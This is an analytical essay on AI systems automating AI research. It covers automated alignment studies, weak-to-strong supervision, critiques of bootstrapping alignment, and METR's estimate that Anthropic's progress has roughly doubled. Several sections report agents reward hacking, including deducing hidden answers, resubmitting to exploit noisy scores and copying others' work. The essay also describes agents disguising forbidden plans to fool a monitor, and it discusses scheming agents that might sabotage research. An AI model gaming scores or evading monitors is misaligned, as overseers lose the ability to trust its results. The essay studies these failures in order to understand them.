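Kirgis and colleagues also asked Fable 5 to improve the harness of their own agents, the same job AIDE² does. Fable 5 read the logs of some failed trial runs and made sweeping changes based on a single example, none of which seemed to fix the main problems. Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have hurt it here and in Epoch AI's test. But AIDE² also had 99 attempts and a measured score to judge them by. Most of its attempts failed too, so it may have succeeded mainly because it could tell which ones to discard.

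The experiment covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions themselves. Some of the core team say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they published the reviews so others could check their reading. Their verdict on these two papers is probably right, because even the agents' own reviewer agreed with it. It is less clear how long the verdict will hold. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

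A system that chooses its own questions has a similar weakness. The coding agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) wrote five papers without research advice from people. AI reviewers gave them favorable or borderline reviews for a small workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and rated their novelty low. The paper concludes that such agents most need to improve at finding questions that matter.

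### Learning time and judgment

These experiments involve almost none of the learning that slowed people at ARC and at the Air Force laboratory in Rome. When AIDE² kept a rewrite, the next round started from the complete new code, so uptake was 1 in terms of the earlier comparison between a human team and an AI system. Nobody had to practice for months or be persuaded to give up the old version.

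People outside the loop still have to learn how the resulting agent works. Srikanth and colleagues find their final agent complex and hard to interpret, and can't tell which of its parts help. They expect this to make the agent harder to use in a commercial product. ARC's staff, by contrast, understood their tools because they had built them.

Judging whether a change is an improvement has not become easier. Engelbart chose programmers partly because their results are easy to check. AIDE² had the same advantage, but some of its rewrites scored so close to the current best that the difference was smaller than the noise in the grades. Mistaking a change for an improvement is also more dangerous in an automatic loop, because every later round builds on it. ARC published no measurement of its own speed, and Weco lacked the budget for enough runs to find out whether its agent had become better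 at making improvements.

Better AI reviewers might remove part of this limit. Chen and colleagues divide directing research into checking whether a result is good and choosing what is worth checking. Agents that work on alignment problems will need to do both, and a reliable reviewer would help them check results but not choose which questions to ask.

AI progress could still speed up a great deal through tasks that can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on known measures. If it is mostly steady improvement, agents may already be able to do much of it, leaving people to choose the measures.

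## AI systems doing alignment research

The agents in those experiments were trying to make AI more capable. Anthropic has also had agents try to make AI safer, much as OpenAI proposed in 2022, and published studies of this in April and August 2026. The agents did very well on problems that people had already chosen a way to score. But the plan also needs someone to judge whether a new model is safe, and nobody has a way to score that.

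### Each generation aligns the next

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe the plan in general form before criticizing it. In this plan, many copies of the current AI system, Agent N, work with human researchers to align its successor, Agent N+1. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that Agent N+1 is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that likelihood is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

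In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains why automating this research might be easier than solving the whole alignment problem at once. The first goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. So if people could solve the whole problem unaided, they could also do it by building an alignment MVP first, and probably faster. This approach might even work where people alone would fail. Carlsmith mainly worries that if AI speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, they may not finish in time.

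The plan works only if Agent 0 is not scheming, since a scheming agent could sabotage the research. Each step up in capability must also be small enough for Agent N to work out how to align Agent N+1. Developers must give alignment enough time, staff and computing power, and someone must be able to evaluate the research. Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote that if Agent N+1 will do alignment research too, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to check that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

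All of this has to hold in every round. If, for illustration, each assessment had a 5 percent chance of approving a misaligned agent and nobody later corrected the mistake, the chance of getting through ten rounds without such a mistake would be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. In Engelbart's loop, a bad tool wasted some of the team's time, but they could go back to the old one. A misaligned agent would help judge its own successor, though a later generation might still catch the error, particularly if the agent wasn't trying to hide anything.

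### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers can't experiment on this directly yet, so they study a substitute called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels examples, sometimes incorrectly, and a strong model trains on those labels. In the worst case, the strong model ends up no better than the weak one. Researchers want it to learn the task the labels were meant to teach and outperform the weak model.

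They measure this by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, a student trained on correct answers reaches 80 percent, and a student trained on the weak model's answers reaches 65 percent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 5/20, or 0.25.

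In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic's April study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for better methods. Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, is a co-author. The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the student had four billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

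Each agent had its own isolated workspace. The agents shared findings on a forum, stored code where the others could use it, and sent their answers to a server that held the correct ones and returned only a PGR. Each agent began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or changing how much weight each training example gets. When the researchers left out the suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their performance. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to test an idea with little compute before committing to a full training run.

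The human baseline isn't very demanding. Two people worked for a week, perhaps 110 hours in total, and they were tuning old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also check their score as often as they liked, so they gradually fitted their methods to the test data.

Tests on other data are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much worse for code.

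The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production. The tested method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from whether the student's untrained guess agrees, and then corrects the labels. On the production data, those guesses were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the guesses poorly, which is plausible, since they tried only one simple way. They also think agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

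Some of the agents' methods exploited the setup and were of no use to anyone. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best, or deduced some of the hidden answers from small changes in their score. Anthropic found and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

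Anthropic chose this problem because progress on it is easy to check, which is also why Engelbart chose programming. It also hoped that agents would find a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, which people could then use to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. That hasn't happened yet. The researchers could measure progress only because they had the correct answers and withheld them, but nobody has the answers to the problem that weak-to-strong supervision stands in for.

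### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered ten kinds of misbehavior that developers already face, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write up a method, train a small open model with it for about half an hour, and get a score.

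The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes. On a single test it is

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

so a model that improves from 60 to 80 percent has closed half of its gap. Each kind of misbehavior had three to five tests, and the researchers combined them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together before taking a root. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero overall.

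The best methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap. All ten beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains also mostly held up in tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke misbehavior in another. These results are much better evidence of a real change in behavior than the April study provided.

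It somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But because the samples were small, only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted as significant. Appendices to Chen and colleagues' report show that instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in these abilities but can't establish that they stayed the same.

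Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety were each given up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people attempted, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. According to Anthropic, the human ideas on deception closed 20 percent of the gap on average, compared with 85 percent for the agents, but the agents' best was only about 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The comparison is a good argument for trying many ideas cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150.

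Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But all of these runs began with a survey of published work, and the agents relied on it. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used a single published technique. In one run without the survey, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29.

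*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. But its agents were building new benchmarks, while those in the August study were improving scores on benchmarks that people had already chosen and checked by hand. Both findings could be right, in which case people matter most for deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* also reports that current agents are not good enough at locating hacks, a skill they would need to check each other.

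One experiment came closer to the bootstrapping plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten kinds of misbehavior in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

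A weaker model therefore got a stronger one most of the way to the released version on the ten problems the researchers measured. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the Petri score, and the 65 percent is a Petri score, so no independent test confirms it, as one does for the smaller models. Anthropic's own training presumably had many other aims. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

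The experiment also stopped after one handover, from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8. To complete one cycle of the loop, the newly trained Opus 4.8 would have had to align a more capable model, and someone would have had to check whether Sonnet 5's teaching made it more reliable at doing so.

The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of it was resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve its code. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The monitor and the agents were both Opus 4.8 and may have shared some blind spots, so 2.4 percent is best read as a minimum. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because the model's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning.

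The study's claims became more careful after publication. The first version said that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. The revised version, retitled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, refers instead to benchmarks that people specify in advance. This is more accurate, since someone had to decide that each benchmark measured deception or sycophancy.

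### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact's alignment team studied how such agents behave during a run. In its similar setup, four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours, submitted a couple of hundred findings and competed on a leaderboard. The team found the records hard to follow because there were so many and the agents' language drifted into jargon. Its most useful method was to copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what it was trying to do.

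In the first run, the agents had to teach a model sets of made-up associations without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily. The researcher in charge reported that every agent had stayed focused, but the transcripts showed that one had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's, and another had submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit noise in the score.

In the second run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that later training would not remove. Because of a mistake in the setup, the score hit its maximum almost at once. The agents then wrote their own harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. A repeat run went much the same way. The team considers the second run its most successful by far, and thinks the agents served the purpose of the task better because they could no longer raise the score.

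For the third, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, with AI judges scoring each draft. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judges' scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text. Researchers told them to try something new, changed the scoring, and supplied a better draft. Each time the agents went back to resubmitting, apparently because their original instruction was to get the highest score. A second attempt with a different model went no better, and the researcher dismissed it, although one agent had spent part of that run collecting useful data.

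The three runs were chosen as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often each of these things happens. The third task also required the agents to argue for an assigned conclusion, which may have encouraged them to treat the exercise as a game. The most relevant finding for the bootstrapping plan seems to be that people who knew the tasks well misjudged two of the runs, one too favorably and one too harshly. The team suspects that a researcher who already has an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for evidence that confirms it.

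### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail badly even if no agent is scheming. The research might look convincing and pass human review but still contain unnoticed errors. The developer would then deploy a misaligned model, believing it safe.

They first distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph has a bus in it. On others, human judgment is systematically wrong, and they think producing a safety assessment involves at least two of these: judging from tests how a model will behave in situations too dangerous to test, and combining many pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

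Human researchers make such errors too, but the authors expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no person would make them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, so the model being tested could recognize the test. Arguments about very capable systems may eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow.

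Dependent tests can provide much weaker evidence of safety than independent ones. Suppose a safe model passes every test, a scheming model passes each test half the time, and we initially think the two equally likely. If a model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all the tests share a flaw that lets any scheming model through, the chance that the model is scheming after ten passes is still about 9 percent.

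A thousand more tests of the same kind would leave it at about 9 percent. Automated research is very good at producing more tests, and agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to produce tests with the same flaws. Running many more tests could therefore make researchers more confident without making the model any safer. They would learn more from one test that didn't depend on the same assumption.

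I made up the 10 percent, and anyone else who had to supply a figure would have to do the same, which is the difficulty in the paper. Shared methods are fairly simple to list, but nobody in the field has thought to question some of the shared assumptions.

### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith's essay partly answers the Institute's paper, though it came out a year earlier. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work only by whether it makes a number go up. In what he calls normal science, such as most of biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what it predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can do little to evaluate a claim except think and argue about it. People have a good record of judging normal science but a poor record of judging conceptual research.

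He thinks much of alignment research is normal science, and proposes automating that part first. Developers would then have an enormous supply of experimental work that people can check, and could use some of it to develop better ways of evaluating the research that people can't check directly. Agents could test whether debates between AI systems help people reach correct conclusions, study how behavior learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, or look inside models for signs of deception.

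This answers part of the objection about shared flaws, because agents could look for them. Developers could deliberately train models to scheme and see which tests fail to catch them. Carlsmith is also aiming only for research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier to check than the work of a superintelligence. So far people seem able to do this kind of checking, since the reviewers of the two conference papers by Claude agents found their weaknesses without much trouble. But those papers were bad, and the Institute is worried about papers that look good.

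Bowkis and colleagues would reply that normal science works because its mistakes come to light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Being wrong for decades did little harm in that case. But an overly optimistic assessment of a model may lead to the release of a misaligned one before anyone finds the error, so the assessment has to be right the first time.

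It may also be hard to separate checkable research from the rest. A commenter on *can we safely automate alignment research* thinks Carlsmith underrates how much normal science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical signals and found very different figures, which would be hard to choose between without any conceptual thinking. The Institute's paper makes a similar point about testing models for misbehavior. An agent that runs such tests has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript, even though the task seems well defined.

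The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for an alignment MVP is partly a conceptual project, because someone has to put the evidence together. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without major new ideas that only AI could supply. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment may be unreliable at this step. The two sides disagree mainly about whether experiments can expose a bad judgment about a model before the model is in use.

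Some of the Institute's proposals could provide evidence on this. Researchers could have non-experts evaluate work that experts can already judge, and see which kinds of AI help bring their judgments closer to the experts'. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. Agents could help run both experiments, as Carlsmith hopes. But a reviewer who finds nine out of ten planted errors may do worse on errors that nobody planted, so a good result would not fully resolve the Institute's concern.

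Scheming would make all of this harder, because an agent could hold back its best ideas or plant errors on purpose. Carlsmith prefers to use systems that don't scheme, or to detect and prevent scheming in those that would. As a last resort, people might get useful work from a scheming system where they can check the result very thoroughly. He calls this option scary, and it would work much better for experiments than for conceptual research.

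### Why people may have to stay in this loop

In capability research, developers can measure much of what they want directly. If agents wrongly conclude that a new training method works, the next model scores lower than expected, and the company has lost some money and time. The equivalent test for alignment would be to give a new model a real chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, and somebody has to judge how good those substitutes are.

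Capability research also requires judgment about which experiments to run, and reward hacking wastes capability researchers' time too. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring because it gives companies a commercial reason to get better at evaluating AI's work. But when a commenter pressed him, he agreed that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

The August study gives another reason to expect alignment to fall behind. Its agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. More serious misbehavior may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and then only in some runs. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving in such cases, but perhaps more slowly than capability.

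A fixed test can also become less useful as models improve. *ReSI* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly improves a model's safety and puts every update through the same fixed check. This prevents the loop from lowering its own standard. But the loop can't improve the check either, and a more capable model may find ways to misbehave that the check doesn't cover. If it does, someone has to notice the gap and write a new check.

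AI can do a lot of alignment research, and probably will. But if an agent writes an alignment test, somebody has to decide whether to trust that agent, and if a second agent makes that decision, somebody has to decide whether to trust the second one. Eventually a person either understands enough to judge or relies on an AI system's assessment of whether AI systems are trustworthy. A company that stops reviewing its capability research can still test the next model to see whether the research worked, but a company that stops understanding its alignment research may not find out whether it worked until something has gone wrong. The case for comprehension audits is therefore stronger in alignment research than in most other AI research.

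Keeping people involved slows research down. In the earlier worked example, an AI research system ended up about 15 times as fast when people did a hundredth of the work as when they did a tenth. Capability research could become that much faster than alignment research if only alignment research kept the larger human share. The figures are illustrative, but a modest difference in how much of the work people do can lead to a large difference in speed.

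People can reduce their share of the work without giving it up. Carlsmith suggests that agents could keep working while people evaluate the results as they arrive and step in only when they find a problem. In the August study, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. Wen and colleagues say they can still understand their agents' ideas, and that this takes far less time than coming up with the ideas themselves. They don't expect to keep up this understanding if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to be understandable.

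If alignment research still can't keep up, developers could slow down capability work to let it catch up. Carlsmith thinks such restraint would remain extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeded. He also doubts that companies and governments will show much restraint, which is a large part of why he wants to automate alignment research.

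## Measurements of AI-driven acceleration inside AI companies

Whether alignment research can keep up depends partly on how fast AI companies are improving their models, which outsiders usually have to guess from product releases. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its internal data. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. Trials with programmers measure how much a tool speeds up a task, whereas METR looked at how fast the whole development process produced better models.

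### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the time of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

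The scores covered models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try these models but learned when each one became available to most employees. A model can help build its successor from that date, which may be well before the public hears of the model.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also weighing evidence that isn't public, most of the METR team settled on a speedup of about two times, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

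### How the index works

To compare models that took different tests, the Epoch index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. A computer then finds the values that best fit the scores, using the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 1, the next four one-point gains in capability raise the score to 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. Near the maximum score, a difference of two or three percentage points can therefore reflect either a large difference in capability or a few faulty questions. METR notes that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on a growing number of the company's benchmarks.

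The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.9 could still be right.

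The unreleased models support the higher figure. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump in Anthropic's scores, with the first Mythos model, and growth at the old rate otherwise. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models rule this out, and that the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A lasting change in the rate now looks more likely than a single jump, although one year of models is little data for estimating a trend.

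### Tasks with clear answers

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Work that gets a good grade isn't always useful. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March 2026 that project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written code they reviewed, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

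A comparison between two periods could still give the right rate of improvement if half of the passing solutions were unusable in both. It would be misleading if training had raised models' test scores faster than it improved their work. One reason to worry about this is that agents did all the engineering for two research papers, and both were rejected.

Counting discoveries is one way to measure acceleration without benchmarks. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Training a model to make discoveries is harder than training it to pass a known test. But a count can also rise because more people are looking, or because AI finds many minor results that nobody had bothered to pursue. Public records also omit the algorithms that AI companies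 keep to themselves, which matter most for a company's own self-improvement loop.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident only that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

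Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested instead that Anthropic may have had the same one-time speed-up as OpenAI, but later, because it got large-scale reasoning training to work later. The best scores in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

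METR's finding about computing power doesn't answer this objection, since a better training method can speed up progress without using more of it. METR also partly agrees with the objection, because it thinks non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. Its 80 percent figure is for October 2026 and relies partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. Another year of scores would help to separate the two explanations, because a new training method should raise the pace once and leave it there, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising it.

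METR's finding probably did not simply reflect its expectations. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, a doubling wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself. A loop with a gain k of 0.5 eventually levels off at twice the original pace of progress, while one with k above 1 would also reach that pace but keep accelerating.

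### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies publish several other figures, which measure quite different things. Anthropic has reported how much code its engineers produce. Chan and colleagues cite statements by Anthropic and OpenAI about the work those companies hand over to AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published a figure for Google's code. Anthropic's staff also voted on their own speed in informal emoji polls on the company's chat system.

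| Company | Reported figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Lines of code | Whether anyone needed the code |
| Anthropic | AI did 26% of R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier | Delegated work | How much faster the research went |
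| Anthropic | The best internal model made staff about 12 times faster in October 2026 | Opinions of those who voted | Waiting time, and tasks not worth doing |
| Google | AI generates half of new code | Share of code | Whether programmers finish more |
| OpenAI | AI routinely completes tasks that would take staff days (September 2026) | Length of tasks | How often it fails, and its share of the work |

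The 26 percent figure is the most relevant to closure, but it is too small to account for a doubling. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 74 percent would take as long as before, so by Amdahl's law research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would have to come from people working faster with AI's help. This agrees with METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Delegation also can't explain how the acceleration began, because delegation was still at 1 percent in March 2026, months after the scores started to rise faster.

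Some forecasters extrapolate from the delegation figures. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible. Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through 1 and 26 percent reaches 51 percent after another five months, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 92 percent.

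### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic says that its eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how large the true gain might be. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes under a range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work.

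The eightfold rise is also evidence against a strict bottleneck. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could at most double both, even if coding took no time, and would have no use for eight times as much code. So either the extra code was valuable in itself, or much of it wasn't worth writing.

Kwa thinks some of the extra code at Anthropic doesn't reflect higher productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers seem to have written about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very rough. If AI inflates Anthropic's code by the same amount, the gain falls to about twofold. Researchers may also build tools that nobody needs, or write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, but he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

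A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which progress depends on the speed of researchers and on computing power:

progress = researcher speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays the same, researchers have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the rate of progress. Working 2.8 times as fast, Kwa's figure, would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling even though its staff reported working four times as fast.

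The blogger Linch reverses this argument in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026), reasoning that if overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the research itself by much more. Linch cites an estimate of about ten times by METR's Ajeya Cotra, which is close to the staff's own estimate of twelve. But on Greenblatt's formula, researchers working ten times as fast would make progress 3.5 times as fast, well above METR's estimate of two. For a tenfold speed-up to only double progress, the exponent on researcher speed would have to be about 0.3. With an exponent that low, making researchers even faster will help less than Kwa's calculation suggests.

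### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR has twice reviewed the part about automated research. The February 2026 report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

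METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The most doubtful answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so participants who saw a 40 percent chance would have chosen the same answer as those who saw none. Participants were also told in the survey that the results would help determine whether the model had reached a risk threshold. Five participants first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

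METR agreed that the risk was very low but said the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating a field of science. METR also objected that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction.

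By August, Anthropic had written in the public version of its new report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Kwa describes a doubling of progress as the company's threshold for concern. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

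In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little when the estimate could easily be off by a third. A company that waits for clear proof of a doubling may not get it until long after the doubling has happened.

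### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's assessment that was not already public. METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most important one in the assessment for a comparison with Engelbart's laboratory.

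Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since a description of what makes Anthropic's research faster would help its competitors, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

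Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capability and safety. That check might have shown whether safety research was getting a reasonable share. METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

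Publishing everything might not settle the question. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, had predicted this kind of difficulty in *When AI Builds AI* (2026), its report on an expert workshop. The experts disagreed about how AI research works, so each side could fit new data into its own view. They still wanted better data, because almost everything the public knew came from patchy, voluntary company releases.

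### Anthropic and ARC

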